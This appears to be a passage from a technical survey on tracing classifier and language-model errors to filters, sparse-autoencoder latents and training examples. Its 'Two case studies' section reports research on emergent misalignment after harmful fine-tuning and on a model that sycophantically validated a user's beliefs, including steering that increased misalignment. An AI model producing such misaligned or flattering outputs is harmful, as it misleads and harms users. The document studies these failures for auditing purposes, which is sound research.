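An auditor is more interested in the filters with negative values. Ghorbani and Zou trained a network to classify gender from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it was 98% accurate on CelebA's test images. On PPB, a dataset that represents Black and white women and men equally, it correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women. They valued each filter by its contribution to accuracy on PPB and disabled those with the most negative values. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly, so the disabled filters had helped somewhat on data like the training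 set.

The same experiment included neuron conductance, a method that extends Integrated Gradients from input features to neurons. Disabling 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy on PPB to 88.7%, a smaller gain than Neuron Shapley achieved with far fewer filters. Conductance was designed to attribute individual predictions, so the experiment comes close to comparing output attribution with error attribution. But conductance also relies on gradients, whereas Neuron Shapley disables whole groups of filters, and that difference alone could explain the result.

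### COAR

Shapley values average over subnetworks of every size, including many that are too damaged to classify anything. COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, considers only networks with a small fraction of their components missing. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. Disable a random 5% or 10% of the components and record the correct class's margin over the best wrong class.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
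3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components left in place. Each component's coefficient is its score.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores by disabling new random sets of filters and comparing the predicted margins with the actual ones. For a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the average correlation was 0.65. Scores from disabling each filter on its own reached only 0.34, so a filter's effect in the intact network poorly predicts its effect when other filters are also disabled.

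To repair a fault, they compute scores for a few images that show it and a few reference images. They then run a t-test on each component to check whether it lowers the margin more on the first group than on the second, and disable the components with the most negative results. The table shows three of these repairs.

| Images with the fault | Components disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
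|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 images with a planted blue square | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |

In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The repair on Waterbirds did not reduce average accuracy, while the repair on CelebA lowered accuracy by 5% on the ordinary test set. In another case, a blue square appeared on half of the aeroplane training images, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%.

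The repairs needed only 20 training images from each group, or ten images with and without the square, but someone had to know about the groups or the square beforehand. For the square, attributing the aeroplane score would probably have identified the same filters, because the square always pushes the model towards that class. Attributing the margin has a clearer advantage when a cue pushes different images towards different wrong answers.

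Correcting a single error is also weak evidence that the method has found a general fault. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. In one case, disabling three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". With 22,720 filters to choose from, some small set will nearly always change a single answer. The edits in the table are stronger evidence because they also worked on images that were not used to choose the filters.

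### Attributing a completion to latents

Filters and neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, called latents. Many latents have a meaning people can describe, such as female-related words in biographies.

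In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used latents to investigate language models that sometimes behave badly. They typically work with about two million latents in a middle layer. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a prompt and a bad completion that the model itself wrote. At each token $t$ of the prompt, record the activation vector $a_t$ and its projection $a_t\cdot d_i$ onto the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$.
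2. Consider replacing that projection with its average over a large range of prompts, $\bar a\cdot d_i$. This is mean ablation. If it would raise the log-loss $L$ of the completion, the latent made the completion more likely.
3. Running the model once for every latent would be too expensive, so estimate the rise from the gradient $g_t$ of the log-loss with respect to the activations:

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

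4. Average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt.
5. Repeat the calculation for an acceptable completion of the same prompt and subtract the result. Average the differences over many prompts.

Suppose a latent's projection is 3 and its usual value is 1. If the gradient along the latent is −0.2 for the bad completion, its score is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If the gradient is −0.05 for the acceptable completion, the score is 0.1, and the difference between the two scores is 0.3. A latent at its usual value scores zero whatever its gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing want this property because they are looking for the latents that did produce the completion, rather than all those that could have.

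$L$ is the log-loss of the model's own text, so it doesn't measure whether the text is wrong. A person or another model has to sort the completions into bad and acceptable ones. Subtracting the two scores cancels much of what the completions share, such as their topic.

The formula in step 3 assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the actual projection and the average. This assumption fails in the two-cue model, $f=0.3c+0.7s$. If both cues are right, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the formula gives the shortcut a score of 0, but replacing the shortcut with its mean would raise the loss by 0.49. If only the legitimate cue is right, the formula predicts that the same replacement would lower the loss by 1.96, but the true decrease is 1.47. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the approximation is poor where the gradient is nearly flat, and mention Integrated Gradients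 as a possible refinement.

The scores also don't add up to a total as Shapley values do. Two latents that point in nearly the same direction have nearly the same projections, so each receives almost the full score. A list of top latents may therefore contain several near-duplicates.

### Two case studies

The first study examined emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. They ranked the latents by the difference in attribution between the two kinds of completion and kept the top 100. Many of these latents were associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

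They then checked each latent by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction in the model's activations while it writes. They tried to make the misaligned model behave better and a separate, aligned model behave worse, and GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, in both directions, and their average effect was larger.

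The second study gave the same result. It used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

Earlier work suggested that the change in a latent's activation is a poor guide to its effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) ranked latents by how much their activation rose after harmful fine-tuning and steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000. The latent that produced the most misalignment, called "toxic persona", ranked only tenth, and the ten most effective latents included those ranked 401st and 573rd. Ranking by activation change also requires versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, while attribution needs only one model.

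The two case studies therefore support ranking latents by their estimated effect rather than by their activation. They don't compare output attribution with error attribution, because neither ranking attributes a loss measured against a correct answer.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It was most active on heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent that either study listed.

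It is less clear what this latent explains about the original failures. Steering with it makes a model's writing aggressive and extreme, which a grader may mark as misaligned whatever caused the original bad completions. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that a change in behaviour under steering does not identify its cause, because a disruptive direction can have the same effect as the intended concept. It also finds that random directions are a weak control, because nearly all of them are unrelated to the concept in a high-dimensional space. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a similar control, comparing their results with the effects of random latents. Their attribution scores add evidence that the latent was active when the model produced the bad completions, but are approximate.

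A model can also misbehave because something is missing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Restoring the one that fell furthest, which is normally active at the start of an assistant's reply, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. A search for latents that became more active would miss this one. Mean ablation could give such a latent a high score if its activation has fallen below the average, because returning it to the average would make the bad completion less likely. Setting the latent to zero would not give it a high score, because its activation is already close to zero.

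### SHIFT: removing a shortcut without counterexamples

Error attribution needs examples on which the shortcut fails. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method for cases where no such examples are available. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

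SHIFT first finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's decisions. Marks and colleagues suggest measuring this contribution with the log-loss on the training labels. This is formally an error attribution, but it works like an output attribution here because the labels don't separate gender from profession, so latents for either one lower the loss. A person then has to decide which latents are legitimate. Of the 67 latents found, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant to the job and disabled them.

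Disabling those latents raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst of these four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the latents still disabled, raised the two figures to 93.1% and 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 93.0% and 91.9%.

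For comparison, they used the balanced data's gender labels to choose the 55 latents that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender. Disabling these gave 88.5% overall accuracy, the same as disabling the latents chosen by human judgement, but only 62.9% on the worst group. None of the comparisons ranked latents by how much each raised the loss for profession on the balanced data, which would have directly tested error attribution.

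SHIFT depends on people understanding the latents. Marks and colleagues tried to apply it to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. A person can recognise a latent for female names, but might not recognise one for a scanner artefact in an X-ray. Error attribution could flag that latent without anyone understanding it, as long as the audit set includes X-rays that the network gets wrong because of the artefact.

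Later work has tried to reduce the need for human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model, or with a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue. The probe needs labels for the cue, so it only works for a cue that someone already suspects.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

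| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probe on latents | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

On the two larger models, disabling the latents was not enough, and much of the improvement came from retraining the classifier afterwards. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, picks latents by a regression on their activations instead of estimating the effect of disabling them. A person still has to identify the gender latents among them. On the largest model, CircuitLasso matched SHIFT in about an eighth of the time, excluding interpretation. A simple probe that uses only a few latents came close to both methods on the larger models. For this shortcut, carefully estimating each latent's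 effect may matter less than recognising the gender latents and retraining without them.

### Can auditors trust the latents?

Estimated effects matter more when the auditor intends to disable or steer a latent without retraining. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared first-order attribution with a linear probe, which bases its predictions on how activations vary with the model's output. They tested both on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. When disabling a single latent had an effect, attribution predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%.

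Attribution also accurately predicted the effects of small amounts of steering. But when Guo and colleagues steered latents at five times their highest observed activation, most of the predictions were wrong by more than half. A latent with a modest attribution score might therefore have a large effect under strong steering, or the reverse, so steering results are an imperfect check on the scores.

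Another criticism concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them. On real models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. The partly random versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better for editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). So a latent that people can describe and that changes a model's behaviour is not necessarily one of the model's own concepts.

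The latents also change from one training run to the next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of them recur when the same autoencoder is trained again from a different random start. An auditor who traces errors to a "provocative" latent may not find it in a second autoencoder.

This instability may be less of a problem for the latents that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur carry most of the information relevant to a model's predictions, while the others have little effect individually. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces much of the instability to a few extremely large activations that dominate one direction. Training the autoencoders without that direction made more of the 50 most important latents recur,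 between 73% and 99.5% of them depending on the model. Auditors can check a particular finding by training a second autoencoder and repeating the attribution.

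## Retraining tests: are the training-example scores accurate?

An auditor who trusts an influence score will delete or relabel the examples it identifies and retrain the model. The score can be tested by doing the same and comparing the measured change in the loss with the predicted change. For the two-cue model, this took a single refit, and the prediction was close. Neural networks are harder to test because removing one example in fifty thousand barely changes them, and even two training runs on identical data produce different networks.

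### Measuring accuracy

The most direct measure is leave-one-out correlation. A researcher removes one training example, retrains the model, records how much the output or loss changed, and repeats this for other examples. The attribution method's score is the correlation between the changes it predicted and the measured changes. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing attribution methods, includes 5,000 such retrained models for each of two classifiers of handwritten digits.

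Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining can change the loss even when no examples are removed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites evidence that this noise is often larger than the effect of removing one example. Averaging over many random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, reduces the noise, but each extra seed requires another training run for every removed example.

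The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, gets a stronger signal by removing much more data at once, typically half:

1. Draw a few hundred random subsets, each containing half of the training examples.
2. Pick a query, such as the loss on one audit example. Predict its value for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset.
3. Train on each subset with several seeds and average the measured values.
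4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. Average this over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the right one. Only the order counts, so a method can score 1 even if it underestimates every difference tenfold.

Random seeds blur this measure too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets and derived how far the noise pulls the correlation towards zero:

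$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation without noise, $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaved almost identically in their tests. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with the customary five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.39, and perfect scores would reach 0.96 with five runs. All the fine-tuning runs start from the same weights, which probably explains part of the difference. A method with an LDS of 0.4 can therefore be fairly accurate on one task and mediocre on another. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from as few as two runs per subset and correct the LDS for it.

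### Fragile, or just noisy?

The first serious doubts about influence functions in deep networks came from leave-one-out tests. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that the estimates often disagreed with retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute such discrepancies to loss surfaces with many minima, differences in starting weights and optimiser dynamics. But some tests saved time by continuing to train the finished network without the example instead of starting again. If the network had not converged, the extra steps would have changed it even with the example kept, an objection that *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* also raises.

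In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what the scores approximate, if not the result of retraining. They concluded that the scores approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained network's parameters adjust when the weight of one example changes, with penalties for moving far from their current values and for changing the predictions on the training data. As *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains for language models, such a score measures how the trained model responds to extra weight on a sentence. It does not directly predict what retraining without that sentence would do.

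This may suit an auditor judging one particular network, but it is less useful to a developer who plans to delete the data and retrain from scratch.

Agreement between attribution methods does not show that their scores are accurate. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) compared several methods on small image classifiers. The methods' scores correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with the effects measured by leave-one-out retraining. Agreement with retraining was somewhat better for pairs of training and test examples whose leave-one-out effect was statistically distinguishable from noise.

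*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". It treats a trained network as one random draw from a distribution that depends on the training data. Removing an example shifts that distribution slightly, and a good method should predict the shift rather than the outcome of any one run. Distinguishing two similar distributions takes many training runs, so a low correlation between predicted and measured effects after a few runs is weak evidence against the method.

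They also weaken the assumptions behind influence functions. The usual derivation requires a single best set of parameters, which deep networks do not have. If training instead runs for a long time with shrinking steps and settles in a local minimum, then under further technical conditions, differentiating through the whole training run gives the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small regression network, the results of the two calculations had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

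Training is random, and LDS compares only average results, so it can miss an example's effect on how results vary between runs. In a toy regression task, the example that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the overall distribution. Removing the second example sharply increased the spread between runs. For a shortcut, such an example might affect how often training produces a network that relies on the tag while barely changing the average prediction.

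Averaging over many seeds reveals a real but modest signal for single examples. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages, then removed 50 of them one at a time and retrained with 50 seeds for each removal. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.36 for an existing influence method and 0.40 for their own. Some noise probably remained, so the true agreement may be higher.

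### Errors that build up during training

Replaying the same training run avoids variation between random seeds. Deng and colleagues leave an example out of one training step, repeat all the later steps with the same batches, and measure the change in the final loss. This test is narrower than removing the example entirely, because a model that sees an example three times still learns from it the other two times.

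The method they tested resembles TracIn but also tracks how later training steps modify an example's effect, which TracIn ignores. Their results therefore measure the error from assuming plain gradient descent, which both methods do, but not TracIn's total error. The table gives rank correlations with the measured changes for three models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula assumes plain gradient descent | Formula accounts for AdamW |
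|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each training step's effect by a straight line. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Rounding and hardware effects are small. An auditor should therefore trust the scores of examples from late in training more than those from the beginning. Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. On two small digit classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the real error was between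 0.83 and 0.89, so an auditor could use it to decide which scores to ignore.

### Removing a whole group

Auditors usually want to know what would happen if they removed all the X-rays that taught the network to rely on the tag. The usual estimate adds up the individual scores of those X-rays, and this sum is often too small. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces the underestimate to the Hessian, the curvature of the training loss, which describes how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. Removing examples also removes their contribution to the Hessian, but an influence function keeps using the Hessian of the full dataset. The error is worst when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because a single example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction.

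A more accurate estimate, the Newton step, recomputes the Hessian without the removed group. This is expensive because every new group needs its own calculation. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead correct for the removal of each example separately and add up the results. In logistic regression, the correction multiplies an example's influence by

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i}$$

where $h_i$, the example's leverage, measures how much of the curvature in its own direction it supplies. They tested this on images, emails and sounds by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting. The ordinary scores typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled ones came close in nearly every case. All the models were logistic regressions, most of them on features from pretrained networks.

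If all examples need a similar correction, the ordinary scores still rank groups correctly, which explains why they were often better at ranking groups than at predicting the size of each group's effect. But on photographs of cats and dogs, the ranking was wrong too, because some groups with larger predicted effects had smaller real ones.

Rescaling does not solve the problem when many similar examples support the same shortcut. In the two-cue model, the scores of the 18 examples on which only the shortcut is right add up to a predicted fall in the audit loss of 1.18. Removing all 18 and refitting lowers the loss by 1.92, to zero. Each example's leverage is 1/26, so rescaling raises the prediction only to 1.23. The proof by Rubinstein and Hopkins assumes that different examples pull the model in nearly unrelated directions, but these 18 all pull it the same way. With 18,000 such examples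 in a dataset of 100,000, the predicted fall would still be 1.18, and each example's leverage would be so small that rescaling would have almost no effect. A Newton step for the whole group gives the exact answer here.

A good LDS would not rule out this error. A random half of the data keeps about 9 of the 18 shortcut examples and 4 of the 8 counterexamples, so the balance between them hardly changes. LDS therefore seldom tests what happens when either group is removed entirely.

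An auditor can still use the sum to decide which group to inspect, as long as it underestimates all groups alike. But if she uses it to judge whether the group explains the model's errors, she will expect a loss of 0.74 to remain after the deletion and may look for a second cause that does not exist. A large group is also easy to miss when examples are ranked individually. Among 100,000 examples, each shortcut example's score is a thousand times smaller than in the set of 100, so a few unusual examples can fill the top of the list.

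Averaging scores over a group reduces random errors. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, their average has a hundredth of the error of a single score. An auditor can therefore learn more by comparing average scores between hospitals than by examining the ten X-rays scored as most harmful. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as those caused by the wrong optimiser or the wrong Hessian.

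Li and colleagues removed groups of training examples selected by their scores, which is closer to what an auditor would do than removing random halves. They ranked 232,585 passages by influence on each of ten test passages, removed the passages at one end of the ranking, and retrained GPT-2 with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token.

| Share of passages removed | Change after removing the most helpful | Change after removing the most harmful |
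|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| 10% | +7.9 | −2.7 |
| 25% | +13.1 | −4.2 |

Removing examples from either end of the ranking had the predicted effect. Removing data also shortened training, which may have inflated the increases in the middle column. The shorter training makes the decreases in the last column more convincing, since the model improved on the test passages despite fewer training steps.

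### Do high scores pick out the right kind of example?

A score can predict the effect of retraining and still give an auditor little information about what the model learned from an example. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by filtering all sentences with a certain grammatical feature out of a training corpus, then training one language model with those sentences and one without. For words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, the filtering cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%. For test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked whether the influential training sentences were among those filtered out.

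On average, sentences from the group scored higher than others in most of the settings. The ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item were much less consistent. With the best method, 86% of them contained the target feature for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the others were still related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A simple search for matching words found reflexives perfectly, so using gradients was not always better.

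Facts were harder to attribute. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Dividing each gradient by its length also made short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." look important, although the same adjustment had balanced the list in the two-cue model.

Looking relevant is also a poor sign of influence. Li and colleagues compared influence scores with a search for texts that produce similar activations, using a 7-billion-parameter model. An AI judge rated the search's top text as more relevant than that of an existing influence method, 2.83 against 2.49 out of 5. But one extra training step on the texts the search ranked highest raised the probability of the model's response by only 0.14%, compared with 0.55% for the influence method. An auditor who judges methods by how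 plausible their retrieved examples seem could easily choose the worse one.

### What accuracy can an auditor expect?

An auditor can usually check the scores for a small model by retraining it. Logistic regression on fixed features refits quickly, and rescaled scores are accurate enough to choose which removals to try, unless the suspect examples are near-copies. Score accuracy varies more for small networks trained from scratch. The correlation for the digit network in the earlier table rose from almost zero to 0.79 when only the learning rate changed, so an accuracy figure from one training set-up does not carry over to another.

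For fine-tuned language models, the scores contain useful but incomplete information. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.46 on GPT-2 with EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models. Correcting for seeds would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall has other causes. On a larger Wikipedia dataset, Li and colleagues measured 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for their cheaper method and 0.06 for a plain product of gradients from the finished model. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the Hessian is approximated. An auditor who uses a simple gradient product for speed may get a nearly random ranking.

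Retraining on subsets was impractical at 7 and 70 billion parameters, so Li and colleagues relied on the one-step test. In that test, their method's top examples raised the probability of the response by 0.99% on the smaller model and 0.39% on the larger. This confirms that the examples push the model in the predicted direction, but it does not show what the model would have learned without them.

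The evidence is weakest for pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues used up to 5.6 billion tokens, with one seed per model size, and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. They tested whether the scores find a known group, but not whether the scores predict the size of that group's effect. An auditor of a large pretrained model can use influence scores to identify suspect groups of documents, then train two small models, one with a suspect group and one without, to see whether the behaviour changes.

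## Planted shortcuts: can the methods find them?

A score that correctly predicts the effect of retraining helps an auditor only if she can use it to find the hospital tag. Researchers test this by planting a shortcut, so that they know what an explanation should show. They add an artificial cue to the training examples of one class, train a network, and then add the cue to new examples to confirm that it changes the predictions. They then check whether an explanation exposes the cue, ideally to someone who doesn't know what it is.

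### Heat maps, concept scores and influence rankings

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on the same networks, which sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs into ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, the planted cue marked images of children who had not reached puberty. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

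They measured each network's reliance on a cue with a spurious score. For a cue that marks class $j$, the score is

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x\text{ with the cue})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

The researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes, and the score was the share that switched to class $j$. A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

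The score detects only reliance strong enough to change the predicted class. In the two-cue example, the model $0.3c+0.7s$ scores 1, because setting $s$ to +1 always makes the output positive. Swapping the two weights gives a score of 0, although the shortcut still has 30% of the weight. A network that counts as normal might therefore still rely on the cue slightly.

The researchers compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. An ideal map highlights only the cue.

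| Heat map | Match with the tag, network that relies on it | Match with the tag, normal network | Similarity of the two networks' maps, X-rays without the tag | Match with the blur, network that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation (positive signals only) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

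When an auditor knows about the tag and picks an X-ray that carries it, the maps highlight the tag. But they highlight it only somewhat less when the network doesn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in normal networks (0.76) than in networks that relied on it (0.71). A bright spot over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation gave the best match on the hand X-rays and also the worst false alarms. None of the methods came close to highlighting the blur.

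The third column of figures covers the case of an auditor who does not know the cue and has only X-rays without it. If the two networks' maps look alike, she gets no warning. The maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But an auditor with only one network cannot make this comparison, and no heat map can highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the auditor supplies. The auditor collects images that contain the concept, trains a linear classifier to recognise it from the network's activations, and measures how sensitive the class's output is to changes along the direction the classifier learns. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores identified the networks that relied on them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The scores missed the blur. When the researchers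 supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not tell the networks that relied on a shortcut from those that did not. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess which ones to supply. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested.

The third kind of explanation ranked training images by their influence on the network's loss on a test image. Influence estimates can be unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence for that model instead. When the test X-ray contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network relied on the cue than if it didn't, even when the cue was the blur. But the auditor must first choose a test image that contains the cue.

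A common check on influence rankings counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This count was higher in networks that relied on a cue, so they looked better than networks that did not. On X-rays without the cue, the check did not distinguish the two kinds of network. It also covers only the top of the ranking, but when the shortcut fails, the examples that taught it are at the harmful end.

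Attributing an output instead of the loss seems to have made little difference to these rankings. On 150 test images, influence function rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with rankings from representer points, which attribute an output, and 0.76 with rankings from TracIn, which attributes the loss.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using these explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

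| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Bad model, no warning | Bad model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With influence rankings, the median rating was 3 in every condition, so the rankings made people less enthusiastic about both the good model and the bad one. Heat maps lowered the bad model's rating by a point, which still left people undecided. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the bad model. Concept scores can identify the cue, but only after somebody has thought of it and collected examples.

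### Earlier tests with a known cue

Heat maps had looked more promising in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). The researchers placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. The researchers compared 15 kinds of heat map with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity, and the other two scored below 0.08.

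All 15 methods scored higher against a second ideal map, between 0.78 and 0.98. This map weights the background by the method's own heat map for the background alone, so the score mostly measures whether adding an animal changes the explanation. One method scored 0.075 against the first map and 0.98 against the second. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that a person would notice the problem.

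The same study tested whether heat maps reveal mislabelled training images. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared each mislabelled image's heat map with one from a network trained on the image with its correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps gave almost no sign of the wrong label.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. For the model with the background shortcut, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. Most said they had relied on its predictions instead of the heat maps, because they could see that it was naming the wrong breeds.

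Some shortcuts do not correspond to any one part of the input. In natural-language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models often learn to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words. In the HANS test set, the sentences share words whether or not the answer is yes. A heat map can only highlight individual words, and all of them may be shared.

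*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* compares heat maps with influence rankings on this task, using the language model BERT. One HANS pair is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly answered yes. The training pairs that most supported this answer included "Inverse price caps" followed by "Inward caps on price", and a pair in which the second sentence repeated the first. An auditor could guess from such a list that word overlap matters. The auditor wouldn't need to know the correct answer, because these scores measure each training pair's influence on the model's output.

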